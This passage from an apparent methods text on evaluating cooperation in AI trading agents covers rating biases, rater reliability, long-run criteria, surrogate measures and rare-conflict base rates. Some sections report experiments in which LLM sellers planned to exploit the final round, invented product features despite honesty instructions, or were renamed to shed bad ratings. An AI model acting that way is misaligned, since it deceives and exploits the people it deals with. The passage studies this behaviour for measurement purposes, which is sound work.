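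Choices like this are a useful alternative to ratings because the rater has to sacrifice something to make them. A sales manager can freely rate every agent 6 out of 7, but has to give up other business to reserve stock for one of them.

### Four faults in ratings

In 1920, Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, in which a rater with a good general impression of someone gives them high marks for everything, including qualities the rater hardly observed. The Subjective Value Inventory may have this problem, because people's feelings about the process and about the relationship correlated at 0.83. The two sets of questions have reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.88, so correcting for measurement error gives a correlation of 0.83 ÷ √(0.85 × 0.88) = 0.96. People who felt that their counterpart had listened nearly always felt good about the relationship too. Listening may build good relationships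 that reliably, or one overall impression may determine both answers.

An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by giving raters a transcript in which an agent listens carefully and then breaks a promise. If the raters still give it high marks for keeping its word, the marks reflect a halo effect. Without a check like this, treating all the answers as one overall rating is safer than claiming that an agent scores well on four separate qualities.

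Lenient raters give nearly everyone high marks. If all the agents get a 6 or a 7, their ratings hardly differ and even a good cooperation score can't predict much. Leniency is worse when only some raters are lenient, because an agent's average rating then depends on which suppliers it meets, just as its profits do. The hospital can avoid this by having the same suppliers rate all the agents, or by asking for rankings, as Anthropic did. Raters have to distinguish between agents to rank them, but a ranking doesn't show whether even the best agent was acceptable.

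Raters also like politeness. This matters more for AI agents than the other faults do, because the wording of an agent's messages is easy to change and may be related to the cooperation score. Training a model to be agreeable may raise both its score in games and its ratings without making it more honest about delivery dates, in which case the correlation between the two would partly reflect agreeableness. A friendly agent can also bargain hard, as "Therapist 2.0" did in the AI negotiation competition.

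The evaluator can measure how much tone affects the ratings. A programmer takes 50 transcripts and rewrites the agent's messages in a curt style and a warm one, leaving every offer, fact and promise unchanged. If raters give the warm versions an average of 5.5 and the curt ones 4.5, tone alone has changed the rating by a full point. Raters can then judge neutral rewrites of all the agents' transcripts. But someone whose conceptual criterion includes courtesy should keep the original wording, because a rude agent may drive away the hospital's suppliers. The National Research Council gives race, gender and appearance as examples of irrelevant characteristics that can affect ratings of people. The brand of the underlying model could have a similar effect on ratings of agents, so raters should see neither the brand nor the cooperation score.

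Unequal information is harder to remove. A seller who gets $38 for a bike doesn't know that another agent would have got $65. The car owners in the earlier example can't tell whether they needed a new gearbox, and their ratings of the mechanic would reflect this. Asking more people doesn't help if they all lack the same fact. The evaluator can give the raters more information, such as the reservation values or the results of an inspection, or ask only about what they could observe.

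### How far raters agree

People have complained that supervisors' ratings are unreliable since at least 1920, according to *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*. To measure reliability, psychologists have two supervisors rate the same workers. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is the interrater reliability of a single rating. The best-known estimate is 0.52, from *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt. They also found that supervisors tend to agree with one another more than colleagues of equal rank do.

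The 0.52 figure became controversial because researchers use it to correct validity coefficients. With a reliability of 0.52, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.35, and a lower reliability would raise it further. LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014), in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, argue that this correction is often why studies now claim that a single test explains 16 to 36 percent of the variation in job performance, compared with about 16 percent at most in earlier research. To show the problem, they applied the correction to several tests at once, and the total variation explained looked suspiciously high.

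Correcting for unreliable ratings can give an impossible result. Suppose four unrelated tests each explain 15 percent of the variation in ratings, or 60 percent together. Dividing by the estimated reliability of 0.52 gives 115 percent. Either the 60 percent was partly luck or the true reliability is higher than 0.52.

Defenders of the figure replied that separate collections of studies had produced the same value. They also cited Robert Thorndike's view that knowing a criterion's reliability matters more than whether it is high. But finding the same correlation repeatedly doesn't show that it measures reliability. Murphy and DeShon argued in 2000 that the correlation between raters does not estimate reliability. Two supervisors may see different parts of a person's work and give different ratings that are both accurate. In that case, treating all their disagreement as error overcorrects the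 validity coefficient.

*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) revised the overall estimate to 0.65, using 132 samples and a method that keeps the largest studies from dominating the average. Reliability was 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other workers, so the paper advises against using a single overall figure and recommends estimates for the particular job or workplace. These figures come from supervisors rating people and may not apply to AI agents, so the hospital should have several people rate the same agents and calculate how well they agree.

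### Adding raters

Averaging several raters reduces the error in their individual judgements. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, then the share *r* of the variance in a single rating is common to all raters, and the rest, 1 − *r*, is individual error. In an average of *k* raters, the common part stays the same and the error shrinks to (1 − *r*) ÷ *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore:

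*r* ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *k*) = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For three raters with a reliability of 0.52, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 3 × 0.52 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.52) = 1.56 ÷ 2.04, or about 0.76.

| Number of raters | Reliability if one rater has 0.52 | Reliability if one rater has 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

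If a perfectly reliable cooperation score had a true correlation of 0.50 with what the raters' ratings have in common, the observed correlation would be 0.36 with one rater and 0.44 with three. Most of the improvement comes from the first few raters.

Supervisors usually know a worker for months, whereas a sales manager may have dealt with the hospital's agent once. If two such managers' ratings correlated only 0.20, the hospital would need to average the ratings of 13 managers to reach a reliability of 0.76. Having three auditors read the same transcript would not solve this, because even if they agreed closely, their ratings would cover only one deal with one supplier.

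The formula also assumes that raters' errors are unrelated. Suppose that 40 percent of the variance in a single rating reflects how cooperative the agent was, 12 percent reflects a liking for polite wording that all raters share, and 48 percent is individual error. Any two raters' scores then correlate at 0.52, the sum of the two shared parts. With three raters, the formula gives 0.76, but only 40 ÷ (40 + 12 + 48/3), or 59 percent, of the variance in their average reflects cooperativeness. Adding more raters could not raise this share above 77 percent. High agreement therefore shows that raters respond to the same thing, which may not be cooperativeness.

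### When to use ratings as the criterion

Ratings are a suitable main criterion when the conceptual criterion is people's experience. For example, a company that sells a scheduling assistant may want to predict whether colleagues will be happy to arrange meetings through it. The colleagues' opinions are then most of what the company wants to know, and the main risks are too few raters and raters who differ in leniency. If the company can also record whether people keep using the assistant when they have an alternative, it should check the ratings against that choice.

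The hospital should use ratings as one criterion among several. Its conceptual criterion covers honesty, commitments and gains for both sides, and suppliers can judge some of this. The hospital could ask the sales staff who dealt with its agent the eight questions about process and relationship, and audit the deals for misleading statements and broken promises. If the audit finds a lie, the hospital should not excuse it because the supplier rated the agent highly. If the audit is clean but a supplier's rating is low, the hospital would have reason to read the transcripts, because the agent may have been rude or the supplier may have wanted a higher price. The purchasing manager's rating can show whether the goods were useful, but it should not count as evidence of fairness to suppliers.

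An evaluator should leave ratings out when the raters can't observe the conduct being rated. Raters can't see hidden defects, how the surplus was split when neither side knows the other's limits, or most harm to third parties. For example, a hospital manager might give top ratings to suppliers' agents that colluded to overcharge the hospital.

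## Deciding when to measure: first results or long relationships

The hospital could measure its purchasing agent's supplier ratings, joint surplus, disputes and share of completed deals after the first order or after two years, and the results might differ. First-order results are available sooner and for more agents, but a supplier can take months to discover that an agent breaks its promises.

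### Immediate, intermediate and ultimate criteria

Robert Thorndike's 1949 book arranged criteria by how close they come to the final goal. An immediate criterion, such as a grade in training, is available soon after selection. An intermediate criterion, such as a supervisor's rating at the end of the first year, comes later and is closer to the real job. Thorndike called the conceptual criterion the ultimate criterion. For the hospital's agent, the gain on the first order would be an immediate criterion, and the share of suppliers still dealing with it after six months would be an intermediate one. The ultimate criterion would cover everything the agent does for the hospital and its suppliers for as long as the hospital uses it.

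Bechtoldt (1951) notes that when selection happens in stages, the outcome of an intermediate stage can be used to predict the outcome of a later one. He calls the final measure of success "ultimate", whereas Thorndike used the word for a goal that nobody can measure completely. Even a late measurement can be incomplete, as when ten years of sales figures omit the customers whom the salesman misled.

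Waiting to measure can also introduce new problems. The literature review released by the Army Research Institute lists several objections to using length of service and promotion as criteria. Both depend on business conditions, people's reasons for leaving are vague and hard to obtain, and length of service is known only for jobs that people have already left. A hospital that measures how long its suppliers stay will have the same three problems.

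### Whether the best workers stay the best

Edwin Ghiselli argued in 1956 that the ranking of workers changes over time because a job draws on different abilities as people learn it. Someone who starts quickly may level off while a slower colleague keeps improving, so an early measurement may rank them differently from a late one.

Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander reviewed the evidence on changes in job performance in 1985. They separated changes in average performance, in a test's validity and in the ranking of workers. Average performance can rise without affecting which worker is best. They found little reliable evidence of the other two kinds of change, and thought unreliable measurement could explain much of what earlier researchers had reported. Austin, Humphreys and Hulin replied in 1989 that performance in two periods tends to correlate less the further apart the periods are, which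 random error alone would not produce.

A small model shows why the two sides could look at similar data and disagree. Suppose each month's measurement has a reliability of 0.60, and true performance in one month correlates 0.95 with true performance in the next:

observed correlation between two months = 0.60 × 0.95^(months apart)

| Months apart | If true performance never changes | If true performance drifts |
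|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Neighbouring months look almost the same in both columns, and only a very large sample could distinguish 0.60 from 0.57. Over a year, the difference is obvious. The hospital can run the same check by correlating agents' first-month results with their results in the second, sixth and twelfth months. If the correlations keep falling, a first-month criterion is a poor guide to the later ranking.

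### Why timing matters more for cooperation

An AI agent with a fixed model and no memory doesn't learn on the job, so one of Ghiselli's reasons for change may not apply. But the agent's partners do learn, and they return favours, retaliate against bad treatment and warn others.

Suppose an agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a partner that cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever. With the usual payoffs, an agent that defects from the start gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, while an agent that always cooperates gets 3 each round. The defector leads 5 to 3 after one round, ties at 6 after two and trails 7 to 9 after three.

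The expected length of the relationship also affects whether cooperating is worthwhile. If there is always at least an even chance of another round, an agent does at least as well by cooperating with this partner as by defecting. If both players know which round is the last, neither loses anything by defecting in it, and by the same reasoning neither can expect cooperation in the round before. An evaluator should therefore record when each contract ends and whether the agents knew the date in advance.

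The effect on a ranking can be large. Say agent X earns $12 a month from each partner and loses 30 percent of its partners every month, perhaps because it bargains too hard. Agent Y earns $10 from each partner and loses 5 percent. Neither finds new partners. Their total earnings, per partner they started with, are:

| Months | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.0 | $10.0 |
| 2 | $20.4 | $19.5 |
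| 3 | $26.3 | $28.5 |
| 6 | $35.3 | $53.0 |
| 12 | $39.4 | $91.9 |

X is ahead in total earnings for the first two months. Y is ahead from the third month on, and after a year it has earned more than twice as much as X. If agents like Y get high cooperation scores and agents like X get low ones, the validity coefficient will be negative after two months and positive after three.

Waiting helps only if the evaluator divides earnings by the number of partners at the start. Earnings per remaining partner are $12 for X and $10 for Y in every month of the year, because the partners X has lost drop out of the calculation.

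The long-run ranking also depends on how easily an agent can replace the partners it loses. If each replacement costs *c* dollars, X earns 12 − 0.30 × *c* a month and Y earns 10 − 0.05 × *c*, so X stays ahead if *c* is below $8. A hospital with seven possible suppliers of a device can't replace them cheaply, so it should care about keeping them. An agent selling second-hand goods to thousands of strangers might do well for its principal by exploiting one partner after another. The harm to those partners would appear only in a criterion that counts their losses.

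### Whether language-model agents adapt to their partners

In several experiments with repeated games, language models responded to how others treated them, often by simple rules. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* used a collective-risk game in which six players pay into a fund over ten rounds to avert a disaster. Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted partners, which always paid nothing, always paid a fair share, always paid double or copied the group.

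For four of the five models, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in the model's contributions. But the models played exactly optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best play was the equal share they usually contributed. With partners who contributed nothing, Qwen3-235B contributed more instead of less, and it kept contributing after the fund could no longer reach its target.

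In the same experiment, a criterion based on only the first nine of the ten rounds would have missed a large difference between two models. In groups made up of copies of one model, both Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units per player in each of those nine rounds. In the tenth, Gemini's players contributed again and Qwen's mostly contributed nothing. Gemini's groups reached the target in every game, while Qwen's reached it in 2 percent. Groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, although one more contribution of 2 would often have been enough. Qwen was as likely to skip the last contribution when the group needed it as when it didn't, so the model seems to have reacted to the round number. Huynh and colleagues also report, in a 2025 study, that older models drifted towards defection near the end of ten-round games.

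An average over all rounds can hide such differences. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had small open models play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against generous partners and against extortionate ones, which are scripted to take more than their share. One of their measures is:

partner sensitivity = cooperation rate with generous partners − cooperation rate with extortionate ones

On this measure, an agent that cooperates half the time with everyone scores 0, while one that always cooperates with generous partners and never with extortionate ones scores 1. Both cooperate 50 percent of the time on average, but their long-run relationships would be very different. Jung and colleagues report that ordinary chat models often went on cooperating with partners who exploited them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to favour the immediate payoff, although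 a brief reminder to consider the total over all rounds made several of them more reciprocal. These are small models, and larger ones may behave differently, but the hospital's tests should include any of its own instructions that concern the future.

Results can change over a relationship even when conduct doesn't. In Erlei and Meub's repair-style markets, the payoff-maximizing sellers planned to cheat throughout. Almost no buyers dealt with them in the first rounds, but almost all did from the fourth round onwards. Measuring results only in the first round would have captured hardly any deals, although a record of the sellers' intended treatments would already have shown the cheating.

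### Whether reputation protects honest sellers

A good reputation could make honesty profitable in the long run, and an agent's later earnings would then partly measure how it treats people. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tests this with ten selling agents and ten buying agents, all running on GPT-4o. The researchers ran two versions of the market five times each, with ten rounds of trading per run. In one, buyers rated each purchase up or down and could see sellers' earlier ratings. In the other, a seller could also stake $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer who suspected a false claim could pay $1 to challenge it and would receive the stake if it was false.

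| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality products sold as high-quality | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Stakes clearly worked better than ratings alone. But the experiment can't show whether ratings protect honest sellers when buyers have to choose between sellers. The buyers had so much money that they bought every product on offer, at prices fixed by the platform. Cheats therefore lost no sales because of terrible ratings and took none from honest sellers. According to the paper's theoretical appendix, ratings can affect sellers' income only when demand is limited.

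Under these rules a seller could spend its $18 budget for a round on nine low-quality products, sell them as high-quality and make $54. Selling four high-quality products honestly would make $16. Even so, only 13 percent of sales were deceptive. When the researchers questioned the sellers before they acted, however, every one planned to exploit the end of the game. If all ten had fully carried out that plan in the last round alone, they would have sold 90 fakes, about twice the average total for all ten rounds. Plans are therefore a poor substitute for the record of the final round. People do cheat at the end, though. The paper cites research on eBay that found a 44 percent rise in sellers' negative feedback before they left the site.

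In the used-car market of *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), ratings separated honest from dishonest sellers. Twelve sellers traded with twelve buyers over 50 steps, and one dishonest principal ran some of the sellers. Honest sellers kept near-perfect ratings, while the dishonest ones fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even when nine of the twelve sellers were dishonest, those nine took only 10 to 17 percent of the revenue. But Karten and colleagues say that buyers did not use the gap in ratings systematically, so buyers may have recognized the dishonest sellers by their prices and descriptions instead.

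The dishonest principal could also retire a seller whose rating fell below 0.3 and start a new one at 0.8. An evaluator who tracks sellers by name would see several short records that each start well. To measure the long-run outcome, the evaluator needs to combine the records of all the names that one principal uses.

Ratings can hurt honest sellers as well. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, consider a platform that can't check sellers' claims and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. If the platform lowers ratings in proportion to complaints, an honest seller's rating settles at:

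rating = 1 − penalty × rate of mistaken complaints ÷ recovery rate

If 5 percent of buyers complain by mistake, the penalty is 1, and sellers recover 20 percent of their lost rating each round, an honest seller's rating ends up at 0.75 instead of 1. A harsher penalty would deter more cheating but lower this seller's rating further. Yang and colleagues propose ignoring complaints up to the usual rate of mistakes and penalizing only the excess.

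Their selling agents were under pressure to compete and invented product features in 63 to 80 percent of listings, despite instructions to be honest. They did this much less often once lying reduced their sales and a note prompted them to reconsider after each fall in their rating. The same agent would therefore look far worse in its first week than after its first penalty. An evaluator whose agents will work without such penalties should rely on the first-week result.

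Being able to recognize sellers didn't consistently help buyers either. In Erlei and Meub's study, buyers dealing with payoff-maximizing sellers earned $55 when they could recognize them and $160 when they couldn't. When sellers were given no objective, buyers earned $184 with recognition and $103 without. Long relationships give reputation time to work, but the evidence so far doesn't justify treating an agent's late earnings as proof that it was honest.

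### Early stand-ins for late outcomes

An evaluator who can't wait for the late outcome can measure something early that predicts it, which medical researchers call a surrogate. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice required that a surrogate predict the late outcome and that, among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment make no difference to that outcome. This is a strict condition. Once the hospital knows the early measure for a supplier, knowing which agent dealt with that supplier must not improve its forecast.

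A heart trial shows why a correlation is not enough. Survivors of heart attacks who had frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The drugs did suppress them, but a 1989 report on the trial found that 56 of 730 patients taking two of the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The drugs affected survival in some way that the heartbeat count did not capture.

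The arithmetic of correlations allows the same thing to happen with a cooperation score. If the score correlates *a* with the early measure, and the early measure correlates *b* with the late outcome, the score's correlation with the late outcome can lie anywhere in the range:

*a* × *b* ± √((1 − *a*²) × (1 − *b*²))

If a score's correlation with the early measure (*a*) and the early measure's correlation with the late outcome (*b*) are both 0.50, the score's correlation with the late outcome can be anywhere from −0.50 to 1. If the early measure accounts for all of the relationship between the score and the late outcome, as Prentice's condition requires, that correlation is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. Evidence that a score predicts the early measure therefore doesn't establish even the direction of the score's relationship with the late outcome, unless *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1.

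Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed in 2019 to combine several early measures into a surrogate index. The researcher fits a formula that predicts late outcomes from the early measures, using older cases whose late outcomes are known, and applies it to new cases. In data from a job-training experiment in California, they showed that employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years. The estimate was also more precise than one based on the nine-year outcome.

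In the example of X and Y, first-month earnings and first-month losses of partners are enough. If the rates of loss stay constant, the year's earnings are:

first-month earnings × (1 − share kept^12) ÷ (1 − share kept)

After one month the evaluator could forecast $39 for X and $92 for Y, although X was ahead. Suppose agent Z sells repairs with hidden faults, earns $12 a month and also keeps 95 percent of its partners. The formula gives Z the highest forecast, $110. After six months the faults appear, all of Z's partners leave, and its total stops at $64. Z breaks Prentice's condition because the faults affect its later earnings without affecting the early measures. To detect the faults, the index would need another measure, such as an inspection of a few repairs in the first month.

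The index is also reliable only if early and late outcomes are related in the same way in the new cases as in the old ones. Past data might show that human buyers who come back after a month are usually satisfied. But Erlei and Meub's buying agents returned to sellers who cheated them, so an index fitted to human buyers could fail badly with agents.

The best candidates are early events that test a relationship:

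| Early measure | What it may predict | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The partner deals again although it had an alternative | How long the relationship will last | The partner may not have noticed the harm yet, or may look only at price |
| The parties agree new terms after a cost or delivery problem | Whether longer contracts will survive surprises | An agent that promises too much has to renegotiate often |
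| The agent's response to a partner's first lapse | Whether small conflicts will grow or fade | One incident says little about an agent's usual response |
| The partner offers credit or reserves scarce stock | Whether the partner will trust the agent with larger deals | The offer also depends on the partner's finances |
| Conduct in the last order of a short contract | Conduct at the end of a long one | The agent may not have known that the order was the last |

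The measure of repeat dealing should be the share of partners that return, among those that needed another deal and could have gone elsewhere, since a supplier with no other customer will come back either way. Threats and ultimatums might also be worth recording as warning signs of severe conflict, but such conflicts are so rare that it is hard to check whether these signs predict them.

The evaluator can stage some of these events instead of waiting for them. In an experiment from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the researchers made an agent's partner break a cooperative pattern in the sixth round, and the agent retaliated by raising its own choice from 3.75 to 5. When the partner backed down in the seventh round, the agent returned to 3.75, then moved to 4.5 as the end approached. This single demonstration shows that retaliation, forgiveness and end-of-game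 conduct can all appear within ten rounds. The hospital could have a test supplier deliver late once and then apologize.

### When the model changes before the outcome exists

Suppose the hospital wants to know how its agent treats suppliers over 12 months, but the vendor replaces the underlying model every six months. No supplier will deal with the same model for the full 12 months, so the hospital cannot measure the outcome it wanted. Combining two six-month periods would mix results from two models that may behave quite differently.

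The hospital can at least keep the replacements from distorting the figures. Suppose the old model starts with 100 suppliers and 10 leave in the first month. The hospital then moves 40 of the remaining 90 to the new model, and 5 of the other 50 leave in the second month. Only 45 of the original 100 are still with the old model, but 40 of the others were moved by the hospital. The proper estimate of retention multiplies the monthly rates, 90/100 × 45/50, which gives 81 percent. This works as long as the 40 suppliers were about as likely to leave as the 50 who were not moved. If the hospital moved its unhappiest suppliers first, 81 percent is too high.

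Comparisons between agents have a similar problem. Hospitals will probably withdraw the agents that do badly in the first weeks, so 12-month outcomes will exist mainly for agents that did well early on. The missing data will usually lower the validity coefficient, as it does in hiring studies, where rejected applicants have no job performance to measure.

Simulation can shorten the wait. Wang and colleagues ran their simulated marketplaces for 30 days of market time before a seven-day test, and an evaluator could simulate a year of market time before a model goes on sale. The outcome would then come from the model being sold, but its partners would be simulated, and the evaluator would have to invent their patience and memory.

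What the hospital can claim depends on which evidence it has. Twelve-month results for retired agents support a claim about those agents, and also a limited claim about the test: that its scores have predicted long-run outcomes across several generations of models. The second claim is more useful, but it assumes that new models resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. If a new generation cooperates until the last round and then defects, a score based on average cooperation may stop predicting how contracts end. For the current model, the hospital may have only the first month's results and a forecast based on them. An accurate claim would keep these apart:

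Among 40 agents in use last year, the cooperation score had a correlation of 0.35 with the share of suppliers kept for 12 months. The vendors have since replaced all 40. The current agent has a high score and kept 96 percent of its suppliers in its first month. We have no 12-month results for it, and our forecast assumes that suppliers who stay for a month are as likely to stay for 12 as such suppliers were last year.

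## Rare severe conflicts and the limit they set

Waiting for long-run results doesn't help with outcomes that almost never happen. Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent and a supplier's agent quarrel over a late payment, and each retaliates until the supplier stops all deliveries and the hospital has to cancel operations. The hospital would care more about this than about a hundred slightly overpriced orders. But if such a conflict occurs once in 1,000 contracts, a hospital with 30 contracts a year would see one about every 33 years on average.

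Completed deals and small disputes are common enough to check a cooperation score against, but severe conflicts, which matter most, are so rare that nobody can show that a score predicts them well. More data would solve only part of the problem, because the correlation between the score and such rare conflicts can be close to zero even with unlimited data and a perfect test.

### The ceiling for a yes-or-no outcome

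The simplest record of severe conflict is a yes or no for each agent, depending on whether it had one during the year. Suppose the cooperation scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the test is perfect, so that every agent below a certain cut-off has a severe conflict and no agent above it does. The correlation is still below 1, because the agents without a conflict have different scores but the same outcome. If *p* is the base rate, the share of agents that have a conflict, and we ignore the minus sign, then:

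highest correlation = height of the bell curve at the cut-off ÷ √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

If scores are measured in standard deviations from the average, and the outcome is 1 for agents with a conflict and 0 for the rest, the covariance is the base rate *p* times the conflict group's average distance from the mean. At a base rate of 1 percent, the cut-off is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, and the agents beyond it are 2.67 below on average. The covariance is 0.01 × 2.67 = 0.0267, which is also the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. The outcome's standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.0995, so the correlation is 0.0267 ÷ 0.0995 = 0.27.

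| Base rate | Cut-off, in standard deviations from the mean | Height of the curve | √(*p* × (1 − *p*)) | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0 | 0.399 | 0.500 | 0.80 |
| 10 percent | 1.28 | 0.175 | 0.300 | 0.59 |
| 1 percent | 2.33 | 0.0267 | 0.0995 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 percent | 3.09 | 0.00337 | 0.0316 | 0.11 |

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a test with a validity coefficient of 0.11 could be perfect. A low correlation with rare conflicts therefore doesn't show that the score is useless. The evaluator should compare the correlation with the ceiling of 0.11 instead of with 1. A correlation of 0.08 at this base rate is about three quarters of the maximum.

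Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling gives the biserial correlation, which estimates how well the score would correlate with each agent's underlying tendency to get into conflicts. This estimate assumes that the tendency is normally distributed and that agents have a conflict when it exceeds some threshold. The division also magnifies chance errors. With 1,000 agents, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.03, and dividing by 0.11 raises it to about 0.30, so the result could fit either a worthless test or a very good one.

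The ceiling also depends on the scores being normally distributed overall. The formula in *Nonoverlap proportion and the representation of point-biserial variation* implies that the correlation can approach 1 at any base rate if the two groups' mean scores are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, though, even a correlation of 0.50 requires a gap of about 18 within-group standard deviations.

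Selection can make the base rate look even lower. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* explains that the success rate among selected applicants overstates the rate among all applicants if the selection method works. Similarly, a hospital that uses only agents with high cooperation scores will see a lower rate of conflict than it would among all agents.

### How many interactions each agent needs

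An evaluator can avoid the yes-or-no ceiling by observing many interactions per agent and recording the share that end in severe conflict. Chance then sets a different limit. When conflicts are rare, the chance variance of an agent's observed rate is roughly the mean rate divided by the number of interactions, so:

reliability = variance of true rates ÷ (variance of true rates + mean rate ÷ interactions per agent)

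Suppose the mean rate is 0.001 and the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.0005, so a fairly typical agent might have 50% more or 50% fewer conflicts than average. The variance of the true rates is 0.00000025. With 1,000 interactions, the chance variance is 0.000001, four times as large, and the reliability is 0.20. By the attenuation formula, even a perfect score could reach a correlation of only √0.20, or about 0.45, with the observed rates.

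| Interactions per agent | Expected conflicts per agent | Reliability | Ceiling for a perfect score | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The expected number of conflicts per agent matters more than the number of interactions. If conflicts were 100 times rarer and the agents differed by the same proportions, each agent would need a million interactions for a reliability of 0.71. Larger differences between agents would raise reliability, so that if the standard deviation were as large as the mean rate, 1,000 interactions would give 0.50 instead of 0.20.

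Comparing 40 agents over 10,000 interactions each would take 400,000 interactions. Even then, the standard error of the correlation would be about 0.16 because there are only 40 agents. More interactions would make each agent's rate more precise but would not reduce this error much.

### When no conflict has happened yet

Most evaluators will have agents with no severe conflicts at all. If each interaction has a probability *p* of ending in one, the probability of *n* interactions without any is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on the rate:

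upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

An agent that has completed 1,000 deals without a severe conflict may still have a true rate of severe conflict as high as 3 in 1,000. With 30 contracts in a year, the hospital could rule out only rates above about 10 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million interactions without a severe conflict.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), for example, predicted in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT conversations at a rate of about 0.003 percent or more. The formula gives the same bound for 100,000 conversations without an event. Their audit found no new kind, but it could have missed behaviour much rarer than that.

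The bound assumes that the evaluator notices every conflict. If an audit detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ *n*. It also assumes that the interactions are independent, but 1,000 deals in one market may all depend on the same calm period. The bound is also a poor way to compare agents. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 interactions without a conflict, so a clean record doesn't distinguish it from an agent that is ten times safer.

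### False alarms

Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 agents, of which 100 will get into a severe conflict this year. It flags agents with low cooperation scores, and the test catches 80 percent of the 100 while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest:

correct alarms = 0.80 × 100 = 80

false alarms = 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995

share of alarms that are correct = 80 ÷ 5,075 = 1.6 percent

With the same test, 14 percent of alarms would be correct at a base rate of 1 percent, and 64 percent at a base rate of 10 percent. Medical researchers call this share the positive predictive value. If the marketplace banned every flagged agent, it would ban about 62 harmless agents for each dangerous one.

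The test is still informative, since a flagged agent is about 16 times as likely as the average agent to get into a severe conflict. If the marketplace spent $10 on a further check of each flagged agent, it would spend about $630 for each dangerous agent among the flagged agents. That could be worthwhile if one severe conflict costs $100,000.

The predictive value also depends on how the evaluator collected the cases. If an evaluator tests a score on 50 agents with severe conflicts and 50 without, the base rate is 50 percent, and 94 percent of the test's alarms in this example would be correct. That figure would not apply to the marketplace, where the base rate is 500 times lower.

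### How suicide and violence prediction met the same limit

Psychiatrists have tried to predict rare events with far more data than most evaluators of AI agents will have. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most models classified at least 80 percent of people correctly, but most had a positive predictive value of 1 percent or less for death by suicide. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a prediction that nobody would die by suicide would be correct for more than 99 percent of people.

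Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, explain that a larger sample helps detect risk factors for a rare outcome, but those factors may still predict it poorly. If a risk factor doubles a 1 percent risk and half the population has the factor, a study needs over 5,000 people to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect. If only a tenth have the factor, the study needs over 14,000. But raising a person's estimated risk from 1 percent to 50 percent requires a test result that is 99 times as common among people who have the outcome as among those who don't. Fanshawe and Fazel doubt that such a strong test is achievable.

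More flexible methods have not removed the limit. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies with 35 million records. In most of their pooled results, a high-risk classification was six to ten times as common among people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide as among others. They then calculated what a ratio of 10 would mean in different populations:

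| Population and outcome | Base rate over one year | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide | 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent |
| People discharged after self-harm, suicide | 2 percent | 17 percent |
| People discharged after self-harm, further self-harm | 16 percent | 66 percent |

The review also shows that a study's base rate can make its predictive value misleading. In one US study of children in emergency departments, the researchers chose a sample in which 47 percent had harmed themselves, and the algorithm's predictive value was 90 percent. At a base rate of 1.5 percent, it would be about 14 percent.

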